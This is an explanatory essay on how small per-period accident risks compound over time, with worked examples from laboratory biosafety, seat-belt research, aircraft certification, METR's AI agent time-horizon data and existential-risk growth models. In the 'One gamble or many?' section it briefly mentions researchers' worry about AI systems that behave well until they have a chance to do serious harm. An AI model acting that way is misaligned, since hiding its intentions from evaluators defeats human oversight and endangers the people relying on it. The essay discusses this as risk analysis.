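# How small recurring accident risks add up over time in biosafety and AI

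## How does a small risk become a large one?

An accident that is very unlikely on any one occasion can become likely over many occasions. Reliability theory, the study of failures over time, began as a tool that nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used to calculate profitable rates, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The same arithmetic now matters in biosafety and artificial intelligence (AI). Laboratories work with dangerous pathogens year after year, and an infection or escape that is improbable in any one year may not be improbable over decades. An AI model can answer an enormous number of queries, so even a very rare failure has many chances to occur.

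### Terms

The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines an accident as "an inadvertent occurrence that results in actual harm", such as an infection, an injury or contamination of the environment. An incident is any occurrence that exposes laboratory staff to a biological agent or releases the agent, or that could have done so, whether or not harm follows. If a worker breathes in a pathogen and stays well, that is an incident but not an accident. Using an incident rate to calculate the risk of accidents therefore overestimates that risk. Here, "accident" has the WHO meaning, extended to include unintended harm from AI systems.

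An exposure unit measures how much opportunity there is for an accident. Examples are a car trip, a flight, a query to an AI model, or a laboratory-year (one laboratory operating for one year). Ten laboratories running for thirty years make 300 laboratory-years. Any unit works as long as the accident rate and the exposure count both use it.

The per-period risk, p, is the probability of at least one accident in one exposure unit. The total risk is the probability of at least one accident over all n units.

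### From one period to many

It is easiest to start from the chance that nothing goes wrong. One exposure unit passes without an accident with probability 1 − p. If the units are independent, meaning that what happens in one does not change the odds in another, the chance that all n pass without an accident is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Whatever remains is the total risk:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

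NIST gives the same rule for machines. A computer that needs two processors keeps working only if both do, so its reliability is the product of the two processors' reliabilities.

For small risks, most people skip the formula and multiply n by p. The blog post *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* (2021) explains why this often works. With two tries, the exact answer is 2p − p², because doubling p counts the case of two accidents twice. When p is one in a million, the p² term is negligible, so people can add up micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) with little error. The error grows as p gets larger. For the chance of rolling a one in two rolls of a die, the shortcut gives 33%, while the true figure is 31%. For at least one tail in two coin tosses, it gives 100% when the true chance is 75%.

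When n is more than one, np always overestimates the total risk, with a relative error of about np/2 while np is small. At np = 0.1 the error is about 5%, which is usually far less than the uncertainty in p. The table gives the exact total risk, with np in brackets.

| Per-period risk p | 10 periods | 100 periods | 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% (0.1) | 63.4% (1) | 99.996% (10) |
| 0.1% | 1.0% (0.01) | 9.5% (0.1) | 63.2% (1) |
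| 0.01% | 0.10% (0.001) | 1.0% (0.01) | 9.5% (0.1) |

Cells with the same np (the number of periods times the risk per period) have nearly the same total risk, so cutting the per-period risk tenfold allows about ten times as many periods for the same total risk. People most often misjudge the cells where np equals 1. For example, a "once in a hundred years" accident, in the sense of a 1% yearly risk, has a 37% chance of not happening within a hundred years.

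If at most one accident can happen in each exposure unit, the number in brackets, np, is the expected number of accidents, meaning the average over many imagined repetitions of the whole run. As np grows, it diverges from the total risk, which is the chance of at least one accident. With p = 1% and 100 periods, the expected number is exactly one, but there is a 37% chance of no accident, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Over 1,000 periods, the expected number is ten, while the total risk is just under 100%. Total risk is more useful when a single accident would be a disaster, and the expected number is more informative when accidents are survivable and recur.

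### Risk in continuous time

For the many accidents that don't occur in separate trials, engineers use the hazard rate h(t), which is the chance of an accident in the next short interval, per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which may be different a moment later.

Cut a stretch of time into very short intervals of length Δt. The chance of getting through one of them is about 1 − h(t)Δt, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these terms. As the intervals shrink, the product tends to exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the integral of the hazard rate over the whole stretch. So:

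total risk = 1 − exp(−H)

At a constant hazard rate, the cumulative hazard H is the rate multiplied by the time. For small p, the result is almost the same as with the first formula. For example, a 1% yearly risk corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.01005 per year. The continuous form is more useful when the rate changes. If a facility has a hazard rate of 0.02 per year for its first ten years and 0.005 per year for the next forty, the cumulative hazard is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and the total risk over the fifty years is 33%.

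Cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A cumulative hazard of 5, for example, means a total risk of 99.3%. Some authors call cumulative hazard (H) "cumulative risk", while others, including the philosopher David Thorstad, whose argument is discussed below, use that phrase for total risk.

NIST also warns against using hazard rates for repairable systems, which are fixed and put back into service after a failure, because a hazard rate concerns only the first failure. For these systems, engineers instead count failures as they accumulate and work with the expected count. A laboratory that reopens after an accident is a repairable system, so the formulas above give the chance of its first accident but not how many it will have.

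### Seat belts

*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) examines why so few American motorists wore seat belts even though most knew they were effective. It estimates that about one person-trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and about one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. At these odds, almost every trip without a belt ends safely, and each safe trip reinforces the driver's decision not to wear one.

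The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 trips in fifty years of driving. The chance of death over those trips is 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000, which is 1.1%. Slovic and colleagues gave it as about 0.01. They gave the chance of at least one disabling injury as 0.33, which is also correct. Simply multiplying the number of trips by the risk per trip gives a close estimate for death, but for injury it gives 0.40, which is noticeably too high. As a rough present-day comparison, the National Safety Council's *Lifetime odds of death for selected causes* puts the odds of dying in a motor-vehicle crash at 1 in 101 on 2024 data, though that covers a whole lifetime rather than fifty years of driving.

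The researchers showed 79 volunteers, most of them students, the risk figures for either a single trip or a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. The figures alone may not explain these differences, because the single-trip group also read a short argument against belts and the lifetime group read one for them. Nobody checked whether the volunteers later changed their belt use.

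Public officials see the same risk across the whole country. The survey behind the estimate counted about 163 billion person-trips a year by car and truck in the United States. At a risk of one in 3.5 million per trip, that implies about 47,000 fatal trips a year. At least one death is virtually certain, so the useful figure is the expected number. Slovic and colleagues thought this difference in perspective explained much of the frustration officials and motorists felt with each other, even though each group was right about the risk it was considering.

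### Working backwards from a total

One can also start with a total risk T that seems tolerable and ask how small the per-period risk has to be. Solving the formula for p gives:

p = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n)

When the total allowed risk T is small, the yearly risk allowed over n years is about T/n. To keep the total risk at 5% over fifty years, one laboratory can have a yearly risk of at most 0.103%, or about one in 975. If twenty such laboratories share the same 5% limit, they have 1,000 laboratory-years between them, and each can have a yearly risk of only about one in 19,500.

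In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad applies the inverse calculation to a much longer period. He disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million, would be worth more than saving a hundred million lives. Bostrom's scenario lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million where the formula gives 1.8, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) He notes that many people in the effective altruism movement put the current risk per century above 10%.

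Thorstad concludes that people should reason about the risk per unit, partly because that is the quantity they can affect. Slovic and colleagues recommended that motorists consider the cumulative risk instead. Either figure can be calculated from the other once the number of units is known, so neither is more correct. The per-unit figure seems the better guide to what a laboratory or company should do this year, but it is a poor guide to whether the activity as a whole is acceptable, because it leaves out how long the activity will go on and how many others are doing it.

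### One in a billion per flight hour

In aircraft certification, which has the best-known limit of this kind, a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Such a condition is a state of the aircraft's systems that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the certification of Concorde.

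British regulators in the 1960s took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that 10% of such accidents came from the aircraft's systems, as opposed to other causes. That left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking a total of this sort would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft before anyone could say whether the design passed, so they assumed that there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

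10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The European Union's aviation agency, EASA, gives the same account in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and states that the figure of one hundred was assumed "arbitrarily". The division reverses the np approximation, which is almost exact at probabilities this small.

EASA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flying hours. Multiplying this average by the total hours therefore gives the expected number of occurrences. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours, for a total of 50 million. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.05 times, with a 4.9% chance of occurring at least once. This fits the term the limit is meant to quantify, "extremely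 improbable", which the FAA explains as not anticipated to occur during the life of the whole fleet. But if all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, the same fleet could expect five catastrophic failures, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

Regulators do not rely on calculated probabilities alone. The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. This caution is sensible because no one could fly a prototype long enough to confirm a rate of one in a billion per hour.

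### What the formula assumes

The calculation with a single p requires a known rate, a constant rate and independent units of exposure. The seat-belt estimate was based on billions of trips, but the aviation rule's figure of a hundred failure conditions was a guess, and for a new activity p itself may be a guess. Slovic and colleagues applied one rate over fifty years, although they reported in the same paper that deaths per mile had been falling steadily. They also assumed that accidents are "randomly and independently distributed". The FAA warns that independence may not exist in practice in aircraft, and it asks manufacturers to look for a common cause, such as a fire, a bird strike or a maintenance error, that could disable several systems at once.

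## When does multiplying up a yearly risk give the wrong answer?

### An uncertain rate

Suppose a laboratory starts work on a newly discovered virus, and nobody knows whether the virus can infect people. If it can, the laboratory has a 2% risk of an infection each year. If it can't, the risk is zero. If both cases are equally likely, the average yearly risk is 1%, and the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives a total risk of 63% over 100 years.

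The correct risk over a century is about 43%, which is the average of two equally likely cases. The risk is zero if the virus is harmless to people, and 87% if it is not, because the yearly risk is then 2%. The average can never pass 50%, however long the work goes on, because there is a 50% chance that the virus is harmless.

| Years | Total risk at 1% every year | Total risk at 2% or zero, even odds | Expected yearly risk after that many years without an infection |
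|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.90% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 0.23% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 49.1% | 0.03% |

The two methods give the same answer for the first year but different answers over longer periods. The chance of getting through n years without an accident, (1 − p)^n, falls steeply as p rises from zero and then flattens out. Averaging that chance over the possible rates therefore gives a higher number than calculating it once at the average rate. This holds for any uncertainty about a constant rate, so putting the average of the plausible rates into the formula overstates the total risk over more than one period.

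The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. A laboratory with a 2% yearly risk has a 36% chance of reaching year 50 without an infection, while one with a harmless virus is certain to. After 50 years without an infection, the probability that the virus is dangerous therefore falls from 50% to 27%. The expected yearly risk falls to 27% of 2%, or about 0.5%, even though the virus and the laboratory haven't changed. *The Lindy Effect* (2023), by the philosopher Toby Ord, discusses the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still, and explains that survival can be evidence that something was robust all along without having made it more robust.

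The total risk levels off at 50% only because one of the possible rates is exactly zero. If the lower rate were 0.1% a year, the total risk would reach 82% after a thousand years and keep rising towards 100%. Ord also gives a formula for the case where the rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. With a maximum of 2% a year, the formula gives a total risk of 57% over 100 years and 95% over 1,000.

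Uncertainty about the rate doesn't change the expected number of accidents. If the laboratory reopens after every infection, it can expect two in a century if the virus is dangerous and none if it isn't. The average is one, the same as at a steady 1% a year.

The total risk also depends on whether the uncertainty is shared. Suppose 100 laboratories each work for one year on a different virus, and each virus independently has an even chance of being dangerous. The total risk is 63%, as the simple formula predicts. If all 100 work on the same virus, the total risk is 43%.

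### Mixed populations

The same selection effect appears when people pool records from things with different accident rates. The statistician Frank Proschan described it in a 1963 paper on the air-conditioning units of Boeing 720 airliners. *Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a University of Surrey blog post, explains that Proschan worried about pooling failure times from different aircraft because doing so treats all the units as identical. In the pooled data, a unit seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure. Proschan showed that this pattern appears even if every unit has a constant failure rate, as long as the rates differ, because a unit that has run for a long time is more likely to be one with a low failure rate.

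Suppose there are 100 laboratories, half with a yearly accident risk of 4% and half with 0.5%, and each closes for good after its first accident. In the first year the average risk is 2.25%. After fifty years about 45 laboratories remain open, 39 of them from the safer half, and their average risk is 1.0%, even though no laboratory has become safer. If every laboratory had reopened after its accidents with the same procedures, the group would still average 2.25 accidents a year.

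The observed accident rate can fall even while the underlying risk is rising. Ord shows that if the hazard rate rises as a power of time, such as the square or the cube, then with enough uncertainty about its overall scale, longer survival so far still predicts longer survival to come. The effect disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age. To tell selection from real improvement, he suggests inspecting the individual objects or running repeated experiments on one of them. Accident rates can also fall because people learn, and a falling rate in pooled data isn't enough to tell learning from selection.

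A similar result holds for discount rates, the yearly percentages by which economists mark down future benefits. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considered how to discount when the rate is uncertain. Suppose it is either 1% or 5%, with even odds. A dollar due in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at the lower rate and 0.7 cents at the higher one, for an average of 19 cents. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only 5 cents. Over longer periods, the high-rate case adds almost nothing to the average, and the effective rate falls towards 1%. Economists have argued over whether Weitzman averaged the right quantity, but there is no such dispute about accidents, because the overall probability of survival is the average of the survival probabilities in each case.

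### Common causes

The formula can also fail even when the rate is known exactly. If a common cause raises the risk for many exposure units at once, their accidents will cluster. The cause might be a bad batch of respirators, an error in a safety manual that many laboratories follow, or a defect in an AI model that runs as thousands of identical copies.

The table compares three ways in which each of 100 laboratories could have a 1% risk of an accident in the coming year.

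| Source of the 1% risk | Expected accidents | At least one accident | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents at each laboratory | 1 | 63% | 1 in 13 million |
| A 10% chance of a bad year, when every laboratory has a 10% risk; otherwise no risk | 1 | 10% | 5.5% |
| A 1% chance of a shared fault that causes an accident at every laboratory | 1 | 1% | 1% |

Clustering makes accident-free years more common and bad years much worse, while the expected number of accidents stays at one. In the middle row, nine years out of ten pass without an accident, so an inspector who looked at a few recent years would probably see no accidents. Clustering is better overall if one escaped pathogen is already a disaster, but worse if hospitals could handle one outbreak but not ten.

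If n laboratories each have a yearly risk p, we can put limits on the chance of at least one accident in a year without knowing how the accidents are related. The chance is lowest, at p, when accidents always happen at all the laboratories in the same year. It is highest, at np, when no two laboratories ever have accidents in the same year. For 1,000 laboratories with a yearly risk of 0.01% each, the limits are 0.01% and 10%, and the formula for independent accidents gives 9.5%. So when np is small, assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case.

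The opposite is true for backups, which protect people only if they don't all fail together. Suppose a laboratory has two air filters in series, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a year, and pathogens escape only if both fail. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two probabilities correctly gives a one-in-a-million chance of escape. But if a tenth of each filter's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a fire, the chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

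An uncertain rate works mathematically like a common cause that affects every year. In the virus example, a dangerous virus would raise the risk in every year of the work, so the years aren't independent for someone who doesn't know which kind of virus it is.

### One gamble or many?

Multiplying up also assumes that each unit of exposure brings a new chance of failure. Contributors to online AI safety forums have debated whether this is true of advanced AI. One example from that debate is a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month. If every later month adds another independent 5% chance, the total risk over five years is 95%.

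The 5% might instead express doubt about whether the developers built a safe system. If an unsafe system would fail immediately and a safe one never would, the total risk is 5% after the first month and still 5% after five years. Running more copies of the same system wouldn't increase it either. Bostrom uses "step risk" for a danger that comes from making a transition and "state risk" for one that comes from remaining in some condition. A laboratory can face both, since a design error in its exhaust system is there from opening day, while each use of a needle is a new chance of an injury.

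Some cases fall in between. Software engineers often expect most problems soon after they release new code, with a smaller risk afterwards. A system that never changes can also face a new chance of failure each time someone uses it. Suppose an AI model fails on 1% of all possible questions, always the same ones, and users pick their questions independently. Nothing inside the model is random, but the chance of at least one failure after 100 questions is 63%.

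For a one-time risk, surviving a trial period is reassuring only to the extent that an unsafe system would have failed during it. With the same 5% starting chance that the system is unsafe, a clean trial lowers that chance to zero if any unsafe system would certainly have failed, to 2.6% if half would have, and to 4.5% if only one in ten would have. This matters for AI because some researchers worry about systems that would behave well until they had an opportunity to do serious harm.

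The main reply to the one-time view is that developers keep building new models, and each one carries the risk again. An AI system that helps design its successor could also make mistakes, as human developers do. If each generation has an independent 5% risk, the total risk over ten generations is 40%. But the generations probably wouldn't be independent, since developers reuse their methods. If there is an even chance that those methods carry a 10% risk in every generation or no risk at all, the average risk per generation is still 5%, but the total over ten generations is 33%.

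Defenders of the one-time view answer that a capable AI with good goals would have reason to preserve those goals and could help keep later systems in check. That might eventually stop the gamble from repeating, but it assumes that an early system turns out well and gains enough influence to restrain later ones. While developers keep releasing new models, the case for treating the risk as recurring seems stronger. The natural exposure unit is then the release for faults in a model's basic design, and the query or task for failures that depend on what users ask.

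In AI evaluations, repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published the results of many models attempting the same tasks several times. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of these sets of attempts, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Success seems to depend heavily on how well the model suits the task, which is settled before the model starts.

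### The half-life of AI agents

Researchers have also used METR's data to test whether AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, fail at a constant hazard rate. A failure here means not completing a task. Most such failures harm nobody, so the results are evidence about the shape of the risk curve, not about how often accidents happen.

The first data set had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. METR measured each task's length by how long people took to do it, and then estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the way success declined with length. Each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, so its 50% horizon is a half-life, like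 that of a radioactive atom:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.2% per human minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all go right, and that the agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

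A constant hazard rate also predicts that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shrinks the horizon to ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of its length. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 0.25 of its 50% horizon. Ord considered this within the margin of error. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR gave the same model a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20. That ratio is 0.36, which is above the prediction instead of below it, so this comparison is too noisy to confirm or refute the theory.

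Ord judged by eye, without a formal statistical test, that his one-parameter curve fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curve. People's success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. At a constant hazard rate, twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the success rate should have been 0.4%. (Ord prints 6.25%, which is the correct figure for six hours, so the gap is larger than he thought.) He suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different abilities, which would be another case of Proschan's effect.

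It is also uncertain how far this applies to other work. METR cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are "cleaner" than most real jobs.

### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on:

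chance of success = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the task length, λ sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate falls over time when κ is below 1 and rises when κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and about 0.37 for people.

These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was impressed that the estimate was significantly below 1 for every model, and put the typical value for agents at about 0.6. The table shows what the different shapes would imply for a person or agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

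| | Constant hazard (κ = 1) | Typical agent (κ = 0.6) | People (κ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 15-minute task | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

When the hazard falls over time, success rates are higher than the half-life model predicts on long tasks and lower on short ones. The last row is a reason for caution, since people can surely do many things lasting more than 0.04 seconds with 99% reliability. The Weibull curve was fitted mostly to tasks of middling difficulty and may be wrong at the extremes. Hamilton found that it fitted better than METR's curve for seven models and worse for seven others. He estimated that telling the two curves apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord noted that for tasks that need 99% reliability,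 the Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's.

Ord had raised a deeper problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Some tasks may be harder per minute than others. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, a curve fitted to all of them together will make the hazard appear to fall. In November 2026, Zhao proved that the usual success curves can't rule this out. When he simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard rate, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, although the true value was 1. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

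Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard rate stays constant, falls or rises during the task, much as Ord suggested in his work on the Lindy effect. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. If the rate falls during a task, the equivalent single task is longer than two hours, and if it rises, the equivalent task is shorter.

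Zhao applied this method to two METR data sets, using more than 600 combinations of model and statistical choices. None gave clear evidence of a falling hazard, though this doesn't rule one out. The strongest models showed some signs of a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only pairs of runs from different batches, so that a shared fault was less likely to have affected both, these signs appeared in all five of the strongest models in the older data set and three of five in the newer one. But the result is fragile. When he used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten strongest models in the newer data set showed a clear rise.

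The method also assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done as a short task. Zhao tested this by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task had 48 steps. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31 percentage points worse on the same 48 steps when they began a 96-step task. If METR's longer tasks are harder from the start in a similar way, the hazard will seem to rise during a task even if it doesn't.

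Checking the arithmetic at intermediate steps avoids this difficulty. If a run's average hazard rate didn't rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points below that square on average, so the hazard must have risen in at least some of the chains. One possible reason is that mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that don't reason before answering, while Qwen3's accuracy in its reasoning mode stayed fairly stable even at the hundredth turn.

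Simple arithmetic is very different from the work agents do, and nobody has yet run the same check on METR's tasks. Zhao recommends that designers of such tests record at fixed points whether each run is still on track, and use tasks of different lengths that begin with comparable steps.

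## Can total risk stay bounded if an activity never ends?

At a constant hazard rate, total risk climbs towards 100%, however low the rate is. If the rate keeps falling, total risk may level off below 100%, depending on how fast the rate falls. The activity could then go on forever with a real chance of never having an accident.

### How fast is fast enough?

Let p_t be the chance of an accident in year t, given that none has happened before. The chance of never having an accident is then an endless product:

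(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If no single year makes an accident certain, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. In continuous time, total risk is 1 − exp(−H), so the equivalent condition is that the cumulative hazard H stays finite. The years needn't be independent, because each p_t is the probability of an accident in year t given that none has happened before.

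Both halves of the rule come from comparing 1 − p with an exponential. Since 1 − p is never more than exp(−p), the chance of getting through n years without an accident is at most exp(−(p_1 + … + p_n)), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, p_t eventually stays below one half, and from then on 1 − p_t is at least exp(−2p_t). The product of these remaining terms is therefore at least exp(−2 × remaining sum), which is greater than zero.

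The yearly risks add up to a finite total only if they fall towards zero, and even that may not be enough. The table gives the total risk for five paths that all start at 1% a year.

| Yearly risk | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 9.3% | 100% |
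| 1% divided by the square of that number | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Halving smoothly every decade | 7.2% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Halving every decade, but never below 0.01% | 7.2% | 14.1% | 21.5% | 68% | 100% |

In the second row, the yearly risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on. The third and fourth years together add more than half a percentage point to the cumulative hazard, as do the next four years and the next eight. Each doubling of the elapsed time adds at least half a percentage point, so the cumulative hazard grows without limit. More generally, a hazard proportional to 1/t^κ has a finite sum if and only if κ is greater than 1.

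A bounded total risk isn't necessarily low. Total risk is bounded on the path that halves every decade but not on the 1/t path, yet the 1/t path has the lower total risk for about the first 1.8 million years. Its total risk passes 50% only after about 7 × 10²⁹ years.

Cutting the hazard by a fixed proportion can't turn an unbounded total risk into a bounded one, because a tenth of an infinite sum is still infinite. Growth in the activity can also cancel out reductions in risk. If each laboratory's yearly risk halves every decade while the number of laboratories doubles, the expected number of accidents per year stays the same, and the laboratories' combined risk over time approaches 100%.

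### Growth, wealth and safety

The most developed use of this condition concerns existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or suffer an equally bad permanent loss. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether faster technological progress makes such a catastrophe more or less likely. It covers only catastrophes caused by humans, including nuclear war as well as accidents.

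In one simple model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The probability of survival is exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if H stays finite.

If technology permanently stops advancing, the hazard stays at its current level. Unless that level is exactly zero, the world follows the first path in the table, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would face the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. If such shocks repeated enough times, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

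Progress doesn't guarantee survival either, since the hazard must also fall fast enough at higher levels of technology. If it does, faster progress lowers total risk, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. For example, suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for twenty years, 1% a year for the next twenty, and then zero. The cumulative hazard is 0.22, and the total risk is 20%. If progress is twice as fast, each of the first two stages lasts ten years, the cumulative hazard is 0.11, and the total risk is 10%.

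That model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. A second model supplies one by adding a planner, in effect a government, that decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they actually consume. The rest goes on safety measures or is lost to bans on risky production. Since α is positive, new technology raises the hazard if x doesn't change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is larger than α, so people could lower the hazard by holding their consumption fixed and putting all the gains from growth into safety. If β were not larger than α, a catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero.

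While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. Once they are rich, extra consumption adds little to their welfare and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of it for safety and the hazard falls. The paper calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

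Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. The model has three outcomes:

- If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant and a catastrophe is certain.
- If γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is still too slow.
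- If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

In the paper's numerical example, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard starts to fall in about 25 years. It eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, a rate at which it takes about 170 years to halve. The total risk from today onwards is about 35%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would lower it by about 0.7 percentage points. Some of these inputs are common economic estimates, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose others to make the curve clear, so 35% isn't a forecast.

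The result also depends on continued exponential growth. If technology grew only as a power of time, the hazard would also fall as a power of time, which might be too slow to keep total risk bounded. With the same values of α, β and γ, technology would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for survival to be possible.

### When acceleration makes things worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample. Suppose technology grows as (1 + t)^k and raises the hazard in proportion, while safety policies and tools, which improve on their own timetable, divide the hazard by (1 + t)². The hazard is then proportional to (1 + t)^(k − 2), and its integral is finite only if k is less than 1.

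If the hazard starts at 1% a year and k is 0.5, total risk never exceeds 2%. If faster progress raises k to 1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but only as the inverse square root of time. Total risk then reaches 17% after a century and 46% after a thousand years, and eventually approaches 100%.

So the case for acceleration applies to progress that brings forward safety measures along with dangers. If AI companies or virologists speed up while regulators and safety researchers do not, the counterexample may fit better. The paper's stronger results also assume that the planner balances safety against consumption optimally. According to the paper, poor policy could shrink or even reverse the benefit of acceleration.

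2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe", which is true of a permanent freeze at a constant positive hazard. But a two-year pause at a hazard of 0.1% a year adds only 0.002 to the cumulative hazard, and it lowers total risk if people use the time to reduce later hazards by more than that.

### Risk from the change itself

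The models so far cover only state risk, which here means the danger of having a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider step risk, which they call transition risk.

The economist Chad Jones has modelled technological development as a game of Russian roulette. Each new technology is a pull of the trigger with a fixed chance of catastrophe, so the unit of exposure is the technology rather than the year. Ten technologies at 1% each give a total risk of 9.6%, whether they take ten years or a thousand. Developing them faster brings a catastrophe forward without making it more likely, and stopping adds no further risk. In Jones's model, if γ is above 1, the best policy is to stop at some finite level of technology. This keeps total risk bounded by limiting the number of new technologies, even if the risk from each one never falls.

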